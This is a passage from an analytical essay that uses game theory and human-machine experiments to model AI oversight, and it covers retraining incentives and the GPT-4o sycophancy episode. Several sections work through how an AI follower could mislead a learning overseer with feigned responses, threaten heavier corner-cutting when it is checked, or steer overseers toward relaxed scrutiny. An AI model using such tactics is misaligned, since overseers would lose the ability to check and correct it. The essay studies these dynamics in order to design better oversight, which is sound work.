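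Outside zero-sum games, the same rule can also lead to cycles or to stable points that are not leader-follower equilibria. Fiez and colleagues gave the slow player the total derivative from the outset, so their result does not show that being slower is enough to make a player the leader. Zrnic and colleagues made a similar assumption.

None of these complications arises in the running example. With the overseer using the total derivative, the learning equations become:

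- Overseer: dh/dt = r_h(1 + a − 2h)
- AI: da/dt = r_a(1 − h − a)

The only resting point is h = 2/3, a = 1/3. The Jacobian has trace −(2r_h + r_a) and determinant 3·r_h·r_a, so the pair converges to this point at every ratio of speeds, even if the overseer adapts faster. The overseer needs to be slow only if they have to discover the AI's response by trial instead of calculating it, because the AI must then have time to respond before the overseer reads the result.

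In an experiment by Chasnov and colleagues, people playing against a machine moved from the Nash equilibrium to the human-led one as the machine adapted faster. Speed alone can't explain this shift because, as Chasnov points out, it would not have happened if the people had also been using ordinary gradient descent.

Fiez and colleagues compare their rule with LOLA, an earlier rule that accounts for one learning step by the other side. In the running example, one step of size γ₂ closes a fraction γ₂ of the AI's gap, so a LOLA overseer has ρ = γ₂. With γ₂ = 0.1, this overseer would stop at h = 0.52, barely above the Nash level.

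If the follower has only one best response to each of the leader's choices, a leader that reaches the Stackelberg equilibrium does at least as well as in any Nash equilibrium. This is because the leader could always choose its Nash action, and the follower would then respond as it does in the Nash equilibrium.

### Reputation

Economists found another way to the leader's outcome, which relies on what opponents expect instead of on a learning rule. Mailath and Samuelson (2013), in *Reputations in Repeated Games*, illustrate it with a firm that chooses how much effort to make while a customer chooses between a customised and a standard product. The payoffs, with the firm's first, are:

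| | Customised | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| High effort | 2, 3 | 0, 2 |
| Low effort | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The firm does better with low effort whatever the customer buys. In a single encounter, the customer therefore buys the standard product and each side gets a payoff of 1. A firm that could commit to high effort would sell the customised product and get 2.

Levine and Fudenberg (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, proved that a firm can earn close to 2 without being able to commit. In their model, a long-lived player, here the firm, faces a series of opponents who each play once. Each opponent sees all previous play and responds in the way that is best for itself given the behaviour it expects. Opponents also assign some positive probability, however small, to the long-lived player always taking the action a leader would choose, which here is high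 effort. As the long-lived player becomes more patient, the least it can earn in any Nash equilibrium approaches the leader's payoff.

Wolitzky (2024) sets out the proof in *Reputation Effects in Repeated Games*, and the product example shows how it works. A customer buys the customised product if she thinks high effort is at least 50% likely. Suppose she thinks it less likely and buys the standard product, but the firm makes a high effort anyway. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the next customer assigns to the firm being the committed type more than doubles. If that probability starts at 1%, it can double at most six times without exceeding 100%, so at most six customers will buy the standard product from a firm that always makes a high effort. If it starts at one in a million, the limit is 19 customers.

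The firm gets a payoff of 0 in each period when a customer doubts it. If a payoff in the next period is worth δ times as much as one today, the firm's average payoff is at least 2δ⁶, which is 1.88 when δ = 0.99. When δ = 0.8, this lower bound is 0.52, less than the firm would get with no reputation, which is why the theorem requires the firm to be patient.

An organisation that keeps the same checking policy for years fits the role of the long-lived side in an oversight relation well. Each version of the AI serves for hours or weeks, and ordinary training on the last log takes no account of later versions. The log records how the overseer has behaved, and the next version is trained on it. The overseer doesn't have to overcome any doubt about whether its scrutiny will continue, because this kind of training assumes that future scrutiny will match past scrutiny. If the overseer keeps h at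 2/3 throughout one log, and the developers train on that log alone, the next version starts with a = 1/3.

The roles can also be reversed. Many users of a coding assistant stay for a few months, while its developer may depend on the product's reputation for years. The developer could then hold the AI to a = 1/3 and let users learn that they can relax to h = 1/3, which is the outcome when the AI leads. The developer would have to keep the AI there even though training on the next log would reward more corner-cutting. Paid annotators may also be short-lived players, even when their employer is not, if they do the work of checking and gain nothing from a better next version.

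Users also see the AI's conduct only through the work they check. Levine and Fudenberg later extended their theorem to cases where opponents observe actions imperfectly, but Wolitzky's notes cover a 2004 result by Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson that limits how long such reputations last. Once opponents feel sure of the long-lived player, one bad signal hardly changes their minds, so the player loses little from an occasional lapse. But the lapses add up, and in the long run the reputation disappears.

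A long-lived player's reputation can survive if opponents keep some doubt about whether the player has changed, as they might after a change of management. Short memories can instead produce cycles of trust and exploitation. In a model by Liu and Skrzypacz, opponents' trust grows with the time since the last exploitation. Once they no longer remember any exploitation, the long-lived player exploits them again.

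Reputation is weakest against an opponent who also looks ahead. Such an opponent may expect the other side to keep behaving as it does now, but still not respond as it wants, for fear that its behaviour will change once he does. Cripps and Thomas found equilibria in which two patient players earn almost nothing, even in a coordination game where both prefer the same option and each might be committed to it.

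### A follower that misrepresents its response

An overseer who learns by trial also relies on the AI to respond honestly. In *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*, Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022) point out that a far-sighted follower may accept a worse outcome now to mislead a learning leader.

The running example shows how little the AI can give up by doing this. Suppose the overseer tries h = 0.6 and the AI keeps a at 0.5 instead of lowering it to 0.4. The AI's cost during the trial is −0.075 instead of −0.08. The overseer's cost stays at 0.38 after retraining, so the extra checking seems useless and the overseer returns to h = 0.5. The AI has given up 0.005 for one version, and in every later version its cost is −0.125 instead of the −0.056 it would have had with the overseer at h = 2/3.

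*Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (Birmpas, Gan and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which the follower's gain from deception can be arbitrarily large. A leader chooses a number x between 0 and 1, and the follower then chooses left or right. The leader gets x if the follower goes left and nothing otherwise. The follower gets 1 − x from left and a fixed amount from right, say 0.1. An honest follower goes left as long as x is at most 0.9, so the leader chooses 0.9 and the follower gets 0.1. Suppose instead that the follower behaves as if going right were worth 0.99. It then goes left only when x is at most 0.01, so the leader chooses 0.01 and the follower gets 0.99. The follower's final choice doesn't reveal the deception, because an honest follower would also go left at 0.01. The follower acted against its true payoffs only earlier, when it went right at values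 of x between 0.01 and 0.9.

Birmpas and colleagues showed that the follower can compute the best false payoffs in polynomial time, so the work grows only moderately with the size of the game. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Manipulate a Commitment Optimizer*, showed that a follower who doesn't initially know the leader's payoffs can still learn the best manipulation by watching how the leader reacts. Judging by results doesn't protect the leader. *Decentralized Online Learning in General-Sum Stackelberg Games* (2024) explains that if the follower sticks to a false rule, a leader who learns only from its own rewards will eventually choose whatever is best against that rule.

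An AI trained only on its latest log would not keep up this pretence, because training would remove the 0.005 loss regardless of any later benefit. The objection applies to an AI whose training or reasoning takes later versions into account.

Being slow helps a leader who faces a far-sighted follower. If the leader learns of the follower's actions only after D rounds, the follower must wait that long to benefit from deceiving the leader. Suppose all payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and the follower values a payoff in the next round at γ times the same payoff now. Haghtalab and colleagues showed that the follower will then give up at most γ^D/(1−γ) in the present to influence the leader, which is about 0.05 when γ = 0.9 and D = 50.

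The delay may have to be long, because the pretence in the running example requires so little sacrifice. If γ is 0.9 per version, the pretence would no longer be worthwhile only if the overseer waited 47 versions before acting on the trial. That would take about ten days at Cursor's pace and more than five years at Meta's. Meanwhile, the overseer would forgo the benefit of leading.

Albert, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?*, are more optimistic about leaders who can commit in advance to how they will use what they learn. They found that in games with randomly drawn payoffs, the probability that the leader can gain by learning from a fully strategic follower approaches one as the number of possible follower types grows. Dynamic pricing with a patient buyer whose valuation is fixed is an exception. The seller can't gain by learning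 from past purchases, because the buyer will hold back to keep future prices low.

The result concerns the leader's average payoff, not its worst case, and oversight is not a randomly drawn game. The result also depends on the leader's commitment. Without it, a follower that reveals what it can do may face tougher demands later, which economists call the ratchet effect. An organisation that wants to learn from an AI's responses would therefore benefit from deciding beforehand how those responses will change its checking.

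### Which equilibrium each combination selects

How the faster side learns usually matters less. By the time a fast learner reads the result of a change, the slow side has hardly moved, so its total and partial derivatives are almost the same. It would have to wait for the slow side's response, or calculate it, to do anything other than best-respond. If it does best-respond, the running example has these outcomes:

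| Slower side | Slower side is a fixed-opponent learner | Slower side is an outcome-based learner |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer | Nash: h = 1/2, a = 1/2 | Overseer leads: h = 2/3, a = 1/3 |
| AI | Nash: h = 1/2, a = 1/2 | AI leads: h = 1/3, a = 1/3 |

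## Experiments in which people play against adaptive machines

Whether people can lead a fast machine depends on how they learn. If they respond only to the machine's current action, they should still settle at the Nash equilibrium, however fast it adapts. But if they learn from results, a faster machine should bring them closer to the outcome in which they lead.

Chasnov and colleagues ran three experiments, each with 20 different people. They published the work in *Scientific Reports* in August 2025, two years after the preprint.

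### Keeping a bar small

Each person moved a mouse or a finger sideways across a browser window. The position set a number h, from −1 at the left edge to 1 at the right. A bar showed the person's cost, and the task was to keep the bar as small as possible. The machine meanwhile chose its own number, m. People couldn't see m or the machine's cost.

- Person's cost: ½h² + (7/30)m² − (1/3)hm + (2/15)h − (22/75)m + 12/125
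- Machine's cost: ½m² + h² − hm

The coefficients look odd because the researchers chose them to keep the possible outcomes clearly separated. The best outcome for the person is h = 0.1 and m = 0.7, and the best outcome for the machine is h = 0 and m = 0.

If m is fixed, the person's best response is h = m/3 − 2/15. The machine's best response is to copy the person, m = h. Both conditions hold at the Nash equilibrium, h = m = −0.2. If the person accounts for this copying, their cost is (2/5)h² − (4/25)h + 12/125, which is lowest at h = 0.2.

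| Outcome | Person (h) | Machine (m) | Person's cost | Machine's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.144 | 0.020 |
| Person leads | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| Each side correctly predicts the other's reaction | 0.276 | 0.373 | 0.060 | 0.043 |
| Machine's optimum | 0 | 0 | 0.096 | 0 |

### Seven machine speeds

In the first experiment, the machine updated m about 60 times a second, each time moving it a fraction α of the way towards the person's current h. Chasnov and colleagues tried seven values of α: 0, 0.003, 0.01, 0.03, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. Each person played two 40-second trials at each value, in random order. In one of them, the software swapped left and right, which made it harder to memorise a good position.

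As the machine sped up, play moved from the Nash equilibrium to the equilibrium in which the person leads. People's average action was statistically indistinguishable from the Nash value of −0.2 at rate 0 and from the leader's value of 0.2 at rate 1, and in each case it was far from the other value. The researchers repeated the experiment with cost functions of a different mathematical form, in which a leader chooses a lower number than at Nash (0.43 instead of 0.59), and play again shifted to the leader's outcome. A general tendency to choose higher numbers when the machine is fast would not explain this second shift.

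At 60 updates a second, the machine takes roughly 1/(60α) seconds to close 63% of the gap to its best response, where α is its rate. That is 5.6 seconds at rate 0.003, 1.7 seconds at 0.01, 0.56 seconds at 0.03 and 0.17 seconds at 0.1. At rate 1 it copies the person within a single update.

Suppose a person and the machine both start at 0.2. If the machine stayed there, the person's best response would be h = −0.067. Moving there initially cuts the person's cost from 0.080 to 0.044, but the cost then rises to 0.108 as the machine adapts. The bar stays below its original height for about one machine adaptation time. At rate 0.1 this is a sixth of a second, too short for almost anyone to mistake the move for an improvement. At rate 0.003 it is more than five seconds, long enough for the person to conclude that the move worked and continue in the same direction.

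One participant complained that the task was "abusable if you kept your cursor still". Holding still is a sensible way to learn in this task, because it lets the machine settle, and the bar then shows the cost after the machine has responded.

If each player had treated the other's action as fixed, play would have ended at the Nash equilibrium at every nonzero rate, so people must have taken at least part of the machine's response into account. They could not have calculated that response from the two cost functions, because they saw only their own cost, displayed as a bar. The natural explanation is that they learned from results, though the experiment does not show whether they compared successive positions, remembered good ones or formed a rough idea of how the machine reacted.

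### Five speeds and a second display

Isa, Wu and colleagues (2024) repeated the first experiment in games where one or both sides controlled two numbers (*Effect of Adaptation Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game*). All three researchers from the original study were on the team, so this is not an independent replication. Each version had 30 participants, who tried to keep a circle small during 25-second trials at five AI adaptation rates. On each axis, the person's action was −0.25 at the Nash equilibrium and +0.25 when the person led.

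These equilibria allow a sharper test than the earlier pair. In the version where both sides controlled two numbers, a person's best response to a fixed AI is between about −0.19 and −0.26, whichever equilibrium the AI's action comes from. People who treated the AI as fixed would therefore have stayed on the negative side, but participants facing a fast AI went to the positive side.

| AI's rate | Time to close 63% of its gap | Share of response complete after one second | Where people settled |
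|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | never moves | 0% | near Nash |
| 0.001 | 17 s | 6% | near Nash |
| 0.01 | 1.7 s | 45% | near zero, about halfway |
| 0.1 | 0.17 s | over 99% | near the outcome where they lead |
| 1 | one update | 100% | near the outcome where they lead |

The third column is not in the paper, but it fits the results surprisingly well. With these cost functions, a person who takes 45% of the AI's response into account settles at about zero, which is where people settled at rate 0.01. People thus behaved roughly as if they judged each move about a second after making it. In that second, they would miss nearly all of the response at rate 0.001 and see nearly all of it at 0.1. This is a rough fit to group medians, and individuals may have waited much shorter or longer. But it suggests that the shift happens when the machine takes about as long to adapt as people take to judge a change.

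The AI did best at the middle rate, where its cost was close to the minimum of zero. The researchers had set its ideal outcome at zero, halfway between the two equilibria, and people's partial anticipation happened to bring play there, so the low cost was not due to any skill of the AI's.

Another 30 people played the two-by-two game with a seven-by-seven grid of shaded dots around the cursor instead of a circle. Lighter dots meant lower cost. The grid showed what each nearby position would cost if the AI stayed where it was, so it displayed the partial derivative. As the AI sped up, people still moved from Nash towards the outcome where they lead, but overall their actions were closer to Nash than with the circle.

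Isa and colleagues suggest that people relied on the grid when they could not anticipate the AI, and on the colour at the cursor when the AI changed too quickly for the grid to be reliable. If so, a similar display could weaken an overseer's position. Like the grid, a dashboard that estimates the savings from fewer checks at the AI's current error rate leaves out how the AI will adapt to those fewer checks. In the running example, an overseer at h = 2/3 who followed the dashboard would check less.

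However, the comparison is flawed because the circle version ran at 60 samples a second and the grid version at 24. If the AI updated once per sample, as the published algorithm implies, a rate of 0.01 gave it a time constant of 1.7 seconds with the circle but 4.2 seconds with the grid. After one second, the slower AI would have completed only 21% of its response instead of 45%. This alone would push people towards Nash at the middle rate, where the effect on their cost was most visible. The display probably mattered too, but the experiment can't separate its effect from that of the slower AI.

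### Why the simulated people had to use trial and error

Both teams also wrote programs to stand in for the human players. An ordinary gradient learner could not have reproduced the shift, because it treats the machine's action as fixed.

The stand-in for the person in Isa and colleagues' simulation works by experiment instead. It picks a small random step δ, calculates its cost at h + δ and at h − δ, giving the AI ten updates to respond each time, and then moves toward the lower cost. The difference between the two costs therefore includes part of the AI's response, and this part is larger when the AI is faster. With 64 numbers for the stand-in and 128 for the AI, the pair reached the Nash equilibrium when the AI was slow and the human-led equilibrium when it was fast.

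Chasnov and colleagues used the same idea, and their simulation also reproduced the shift in people's behaviour. But we can't infer from its details how long real people wait. The simulated person waits longer when the machine's rate is higher, from four updates near rate 0.01 to about 32 near rate 0.1. As a result, the simulated person sees about 3% of the machine's response at the lower rate and 95% at the higher one, partly because the machine is faster and partly because the simulated person waits longer.

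### Machines that learn how people react

The machine chose a number in the first experiment and a rule, m = Lh, in the other two, where L set how strongly it followed the person. The rule started as exact copying (L = 1), and the machine revised it after each of ten pairs of 20-second trials.

In the second experiment, the machine estimated how people react. It played its usual rule in one trial and added a small constant in the other. If the constant is 0.06, a person who responds optimally moves from 0.2 to 0.19, and the machine's number goes from 0.2 to 0.25. The machine calculates that the person moves 0.2 units in the opposite direction for each unit the machine moves, and raises L to about 1.17, the best value against someone who reacts that way. It then estimates the reaction again.

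In theory, this process ends with L at about 1.35 and the person moving 0.54 units in the opposite direction for each unit the machine moves. Each side then correctly predicts the other's reaction, an outcome economists call a consistent conjectural variations equilibrium. Both final slopes matched the theory. People's actions also moved away from the human-led equilibrium, but not all the way to the predicted point. The preprint's main text describes this shift as not significant, which conflicts with its table of tests and with Chasnov's thesis.

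Modelling the human made the machine worse off. At the predicted outcome its cost is 0.043, more than double the 0.020 it had when it simply copied, while the person's cost falls from 0.080 to 0.060. The machine had repeated the fixed-opponent mistake at a higher level. Each time it revised its rule, it now assumed that the person's way of reacting, rather than their action, would stay the same, but people reacted differently once the rule changed.

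The third machine avoided this mistake without estimating anything about people. It was an outcome-based learner that chose rules instead of numbers. It played two slightly different values of L in a pair of trials, compared its median cost in each, and moved L toward the value with the lower cost. People had adjusted to both rules by the time it compared the costs.

This machine learned to follow people less closely. The person benefits from moving right mainly because this raises the machine's number towards 0.7, where the person wants it. That benefit shrinks as the machine follows less. At L = 5/11, it exactly offsets the direct loss from moving when h is zero, so the person stays there and the outcome is ideal for the machine. This is a reverse Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the leader commits to a rule for responding to the follower, and the follower then chooses the best action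 under that rule.

The machine can do better by committing to a rule than by committing to a fixed value of m. If it could only fix m in advance, its best choice would be −0.08, with a cost of 0.016, whereas the rule brings its cost to zero. Under the rule, the person's cost is 0.096, which is higher than the 0.080 from leading but lower than the 0.144 at Nash.

Play clearly moved from the human-led equilibrium towards the machine's optimum, but the evidence that it reached it is weaker. The final actions did not differ significantly from zero, but they were 0.7 standard deviations away on average, with P-values of 0.06 and 0.07. The t statistics, effect sizes and P-values in the preprint are also consistent with about ten observations, not the 20 people it describes, and a test that small could easily miss a real gap. The final slope did differ significantly from 5/11, which Chasnov thinks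 may reflect a bias in how the machine estimated its gradient. Two further runs make the overall result more convincing. In one, the machine initially did not respond to the person's actions (L = 0). In the other, the researchers tried nine positions for the machine's optimum. Play moved to the machine's optimum in both runs.

Rules of this kind would matter for oversight if an AI could detect how closely people were checking it. In the running example, the AI could cut half of all possible corners while nobody checks (a = 1/2) and every corner as soon as anyone does (a = 1). The overseer's cost is then 0.5 with no checking and at h = 1, and higher at every other level of checking, so checking never helps. If the overseer stops checking, the AI's training cost is −0.375, well below the −0.167 it gets by leading with a fixed amount of corner-cutting. The rule depends on the threat to cut every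 corner when checked, which training on a single log would remove. A training process that compared whole rules by their eventual results could keep that threat.

### How much carries over to oversight

Part of the main result follows from the experiments' design. At rate 0, both teams fixed the machine at its Nash action, so anyone who minimized their cost would end up at the Nash equilibrium. At rate 1, the machine responded at once, so anyone who minimized their cost would end up at the human-led equilibrium. Neither condition required strategic thinking, because people only had to find the lowest point on a curve, and they were good at it.

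Isa and colleagues' intermediate rate of 0.001 tests slow adaptation better than a rate of 0, because the AI does move. Against someone who held still, it would complete 78% of its response within the 25-second trial. People nevertheless ended near the Nash equilibrium, as expected if they judge their moves too soon.

Nash outcomes also appear in movement tasks without a fast machine. In *Nash Equilibria in Multi-Agent Motor Interactions*, Braun, Ortega and Wolpert (2009) had pairs of people play physical versions of the prisoner's dilemma and a rope-pulling game. The pairs mostly reached Nash solutions, but when one person played both sides, using both hands, the solutions were cooperative. In *Model predictive game control for personalized and targeted interactive assistance*, ten people did a tracking task with a machine that continually estimated their goals. Its estimates levelled off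 within about 15 seconds, at what the paper calls "apparent Nash equilibria". The qualifier "apparent" is important because the controller's model of the human already assumes this kind of behaviour.

An overseer has a harder job than the people in these games. The researchers assigned each person a cost and displayed it continuously as a bar that took the machine's response into account. An overseer has no such display, and some of the harm from uncaught shortcuts may appear only months later. The sessions in Chasnov and colleagues' study lasted 10 to 14 minutes and paid a flat two dollars, so participants had no financial reason to keep the bar small. Chasnov cautions that people may not act optimally when they have many things to control at once.

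Both teams used machines that adapted to live behaviour, either many times a second or between trials a few seconds apart, rather than models retrained offline. People could therefore see the effect of a move almost at once. The experiments show that people can lead without knowing anything about the machine's goals, provided they see the consequences quickly. With a batch-trained AI, an overseer would have to hold a new level of checking through at least one retraining before judging its effect, and we cannot tell from these experiments whether people would wait that long.

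People also differ in how much they account for an opponent's reaction. In *Belief over Reward in Human and AI Competition*, Griessinger, Coricelli and Khamassi had 76 people play a competitive two-choice game for 100 rounds against each of two learning algorithms. One algorithm responded to how often the person had made each choice, and the other also accounted for how its own choices influenced the person. Participants knew they were playing against an adaptive program.

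The researchers then asked which learning model best explained each person's choices. In an earlier experiment with 64 people playing one another, a model in which players track how their own choices change the opponent's behaviour fitted most people best. Simpler models, including some that assume the opponent's past habits will continue, were a better fit for nearly a third of the players. Griessinger and colleagues found much the same distribution when people played against the algorithms.

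Waiting does not help in this game, unlike the one with the bar, because players receive each round's payoff before the opponent reacts to it. They have to work out their influence over several rounds. Overseers are in a similar position if they feel the burden of checking immediately but see the AI's response only after the next release. A sizeable minority of them may therefore act as fixed-opponent learners even when the AI adapts fast enough for them to lead.

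## Whether AI training takes the overseer's response into account

In a laboratory experiment, one machine steered people to its own optimum because the researchers had programmed it to compare rules after people had adjusted to them. A deployed AI can come to steer people in the same way, without anyone intending it, if developers train it or choose between versions using measurements taken after people have reacted to a change in its behaviour.

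Let J be the AI's training cost, ½a² − a(1−h), and h*(a) the overseer's best response to corner-cutting a. The total derivative is:

dJ/da = ∂J/∂a + (∂J/∂h)·(dh*/da)

The first term, a − (1−h), is the effect of cutting more corners while scrutiny stays the same. The second term, a × 1, is the effect of the extra scrutiny that follows. Scrutiny hurts the AI in proportion to the corners it cuts, a, and the overseer's best response rises one for one with a. At the Nash equilibrium the first term is zero and the second is 1/2, so an AI whose training accounted for both terms would cut fewer corners.

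### What training on a log optimises

Ordinary retraining uses only the first term. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) defines it as repeatedly choosing the model with the lowest loss on the data that the deployed model generated, then deploying that choice. A model is performatively stable if this process leaves it unchanged. A performatively optimal model has the lowest loss when each model is evaluated on the data that its own deployment generates, and finding it requires the total derivative. In the running example, if overseers always finish adjusting, the stable model is the Nash outcome, a = 1/2, and the optimal model is the AI-led outcome, a = 1/3.

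The usual ways of learning from supervision fit this definition. A model that imitates people's corrections learns from what they noticed in an older version. A reward model fitted to old ratings predicts the scores people would give if they were as attentive as the raters were at the time. Developers can train against that reward model for as long as they like without changing anyone's scrutiny, because no person is involved.

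Ratings do capture some of the overseer's reactions, though. An annotator scores a reply just after reading it, so the score reflects any effect the reply had on the annotator's judgement. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, suggest that this could be why training on human ratings encourages flattery, an air of authority and the hiding of information. Such training still misses reactions that take weeks, such as a user's gradual loss of trust in an AI that flatters them.

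A learner can influence people even when its training doesn't account for that influence. In one of Hardt's examples, a video platform predicts how long people will watch each video and promotes those with high predictions, which raises their actual watch time. Suppose a video's watch time is its quality plus half the prediction. If its quality and the first prediction are both 1, retraining raises the prediction to 1.5, then 1.75, and so on toward 2. Half of that final watch time comes from the platform's promotion, although increasing watch time was never a training objective.

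*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) adds people whose tastes change. In each round of its model, users pick the output they like best from several candidates, and the AI trains on their picks. Users' preferences then drift towards what the new version produces. Suppose users see two candidates at a time, the AI at first produces two kinds of output equally often, and users choose the first kind 60% of the time when they see one of each. The first kind's share rises to 55% after one round and 60% after two, even before anyone's taste has drifted.

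If developers train only on selected outputs, an output with a big enough head start, both in the AI and in users' preferences, eventually displaces all the others. Wei and colleagues proved that mixing in enough fixed reference data prevents this and makes the system settle at the same point wherever it starts. The lock-in arises because the AI and its users keep reacting to each other's current state, not because training favours outputs that users will come to like.

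### Short and long release tests

Developers who test candidate versions on real users can include the second term of the derivative by running the test for longer. Suppose overseers are at h = 0.5 and the two candidates have a = 0.5 and a = 0.4. As before, the more careful candidate, a = 0.4, starts with a worse training cost than the other (−0.12 compared with −0.125), but its cost reaches −0.16 once its overseers have relaxed.

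If a separate group of overseers works with each candidate and τ is two weeks, the careful candidate's average cost is −0.124 over a three-day test and −0.129 over a seven-day test. The three-day test therefore selects the candidate that cuts more corners, and the seven-day test selects the careful one. The selection changes at a test length of just under four days.

More generally, let ρ now be the fraction of the overseer's response that the developers' measurements include. The second term of the derivative becomes ρa, and the process comes to rest when a − (1−h) + ρa = 0. Overseers do respond in full eventually, so h = a and

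a = 1/(2+ρ)

For tests that average the cost over their whole length, with τ still two weeks, this gives:

| Length of test | Share of response counted (ρ) | Corner-cutting and scrutiny (a = h) | AI's training cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too short for any reaction | 0 | 0.500 | −0.125 |
| 3 days | 0.10 | 0.476 | −0.136 |
| 7 days | 0.21 | 0.452 | −0.146 |
| 6 weeks | 0.68 | 0.373 | −0.164 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 0.333 | −0.167 |

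These figures assume that only the choice between candidates determines a. If the developers also train each candidate on the latest log, that training pulls a back towards 1/2.

How developers assign work matters as much as the length of the test. Suppose the same overseers handle both candidates' work in random order, without knowing which candidate did what. They will settle on one level of scrutiny for everything, say 0.45. At that level the cost is −0.15 for a = 0.5 and −0.14 for a = 0.4. The careful candidate loses however long the test runs, because its rival also benefits from the overseers it has made more relaxed.

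A heavier penalty on shortcuts can have the same effect as a longer test. Hardt adds a penalty on large predictions to keep retraining stable when a model strongly influences its own data. Adding a similar penalty, ½δa², to the AI's training cost in the running example moves the resting point for a fixed-opponent learner to a = 1/(2+δ). With δ = 1, the AI behaves exactly as if it had foreseen the overseer's whole response. This penalty is harder to implement than to specify, because training would have to penalise shortcuts the overseers missed.

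### Longer horizons can help or harm

In the running example, the AI becomes more careful when training accounts for more of the human response, because people punish corner-cutting by checking more. Carroll and colleagues describe a similar case with clickbait. A recommender that optimizes only for the next click will always choose clickbait, while one that optimizes over a longer horizon can learn that clickbait reduces users' trust. This was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

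Their other main example goes the opposite way. A recommender can show conspiracy theories to a user called Bob, who dislikes them at first but comes to like them. The recommender loses 100 points on the first exposure and gains 100 on each later one, so changing Bob's mind yields a net gain from the third exposure onwards. Carroll and colleagues also proved a more general result for people whose tastes can change permanently. If the average reward would be sufficiently higher after the change, a system that maximises reward over a long enough horizon will always cause it.

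Whether a longer horizon is safer therefore depends on how overseers adapt. Shortcuts earn the AI less reward if overseers discover them and check more, but flattery earns it more if overseers come to like being flattered.

Developers can also try to keep the human response out of the score. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) describes a recommender that is rewarded for the clicks predicted by a model of users' original opinions, instead of for actual clicks. The recommender gains nothing by changing users' opinions, as long as the predictions don't include the effects of the change. The equivalent in oversight would be to score every candidate at the level of scrutiny recorded before the test.

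Carroll and colleagues show that an AI system that maximises a user's earlier preferences can still influence that user. If the user was already a conspiracy theorist when the developers recorded his preferences, the system will keep showing him conspiracy theories, and will push him back towards them if he loses interest.

Delayed scoring carries a different risk. Developers may want to revise the reward for a piece of work months later, when a hidden fault appears. *Scheming AIs* (2023) cautions that such revisions can lengthen the period an AI cares about. An AI that wants its recorded reward never to be lowered would have a reason to gain and keep power long after the task ended.

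### Krueger's tests of hidden incentives

A learner that considers only immediate reward can start acting on later effects when developers add a selection process around it. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike showed this with two very small tests in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (2020). They call an incentive hidden when a learner behaves as if it did not exist, and the tests check whether changing the training method reveals it.

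In the first test, a program predicts two random numbers, each with a mean of zero. The best prediction for both is zero. However, if the program predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying in the next round and becomes easy to predict. The program can therefore reduce its later error by accepting at least 0.25 of extra squared error now.

The second test is a prisoner's dilemma that the program plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its reward by 0.5 in the current round and raises it by 1 in the next. A program that always defects gets −0.5 per round, and one that always cooperates gets 0. The researchers set the program to maximise only the current round's reward, so it should defect.

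Ordinary learning methods almost always behaved as intended. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. With large populations, the learners often gave up current reward for future reward, although the researchers had not changed the reward or the loss. The selection step favoured learners whose earlier choices had made their current task easier. The effect was stronger with larger populations and more frequent selection.

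The effect appeared even when selection took place after every round, so a longer horizon cannot be the whole explanation. Krueger and colleagues think selection also exploits a correlation. A program that cooperates now probably cooperated in the last round too, so cooperation tends to coincide with high reward. They tested this using Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action, with no selection step and no weight on future reward. In three of five runs, it kept cooperating 80–90% of the time.

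The same kind of correlation could affect an AI trained on pooled logs. Suppose one log comes from a period with a = h = 0.5 and another from a period with a = h = 0.4. At the second log's level of scrutiny, cutting more corners would lower the training cost. But the second log has both less corner-cutting and a lower cost than the first (−0.16 against −0.125), because the overseers had relaxed. A training method that compared the logs without adjusting for scrutiny would therefore teach the AI to cut fewer corners, even though nobody designed it to account for how overseers respond. Krueger and colleagues call offline training a "potentially brittle" way to hide incentives, since developers may not know what could reveal them.

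The researchers also simulated a news recommender whose choices changed users' interests and how often different kinds of user came back. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests more and shifted the mix of users faster. Only learners with accuracy above 60% showed this extra shift. Because the influence on users was built into the simulation, the result concerns how much selection amplifies that influence, not how easily recommendations change real people.

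The proposed remedy, context swapping, rotates the learners through several copies of the environment, so that if a learner gives up reward now to improve its environment later, the next learner to arrive gets the benefit. This mostly worked in the two small tests but not in the news simulation. It relies on the same effect as having overseers handle two candidates' work in random order, where if one candidate's careful work leads overseers to relax their scrutiny, its rival benefits too.

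These tests are much simpler than the release of a language model. The learner in the prisoner's dilemma had a single adjustable number, and selection acted on it repeatedly. A company that chooses the best of 16 candidates gets at most four bits of information from each choice, which is very little for steering a model with billions of weights. Release decisions alone are therefore likely to shape models slowly. The pressure on models would be much stronger if developers used the same long-run measurements as a training reward.

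### The GPT-4o update and the length of the test

The sycophantic GPT-4o update shows how hard it can be to tell a test that is too short from one that measures the wrong thing. The thumbs-up reward covered single replies, but the trial before release covered a longer period. In *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report that OpenAI tested a handful of candidate versions on some of its users. Four employees told them that users preferred the winning version's responses and were more likely to come back to it daily.

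Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and relied on the trial users' judgment instead. Within two days of the release, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as expected.

In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and said it had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. It planned to give long-term satisfaction much more weight, which corresponds to raising ρ in the running example.

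This can only be part of the explanation. Users complained immediately, and the company reversed the update within days, so users had little time to change their habits. The later account, which points to a missing test for sycophancy, fits the timing better. A longer trial with the same measurements might not have helped, because the winning candidate was already ahead on daily return.

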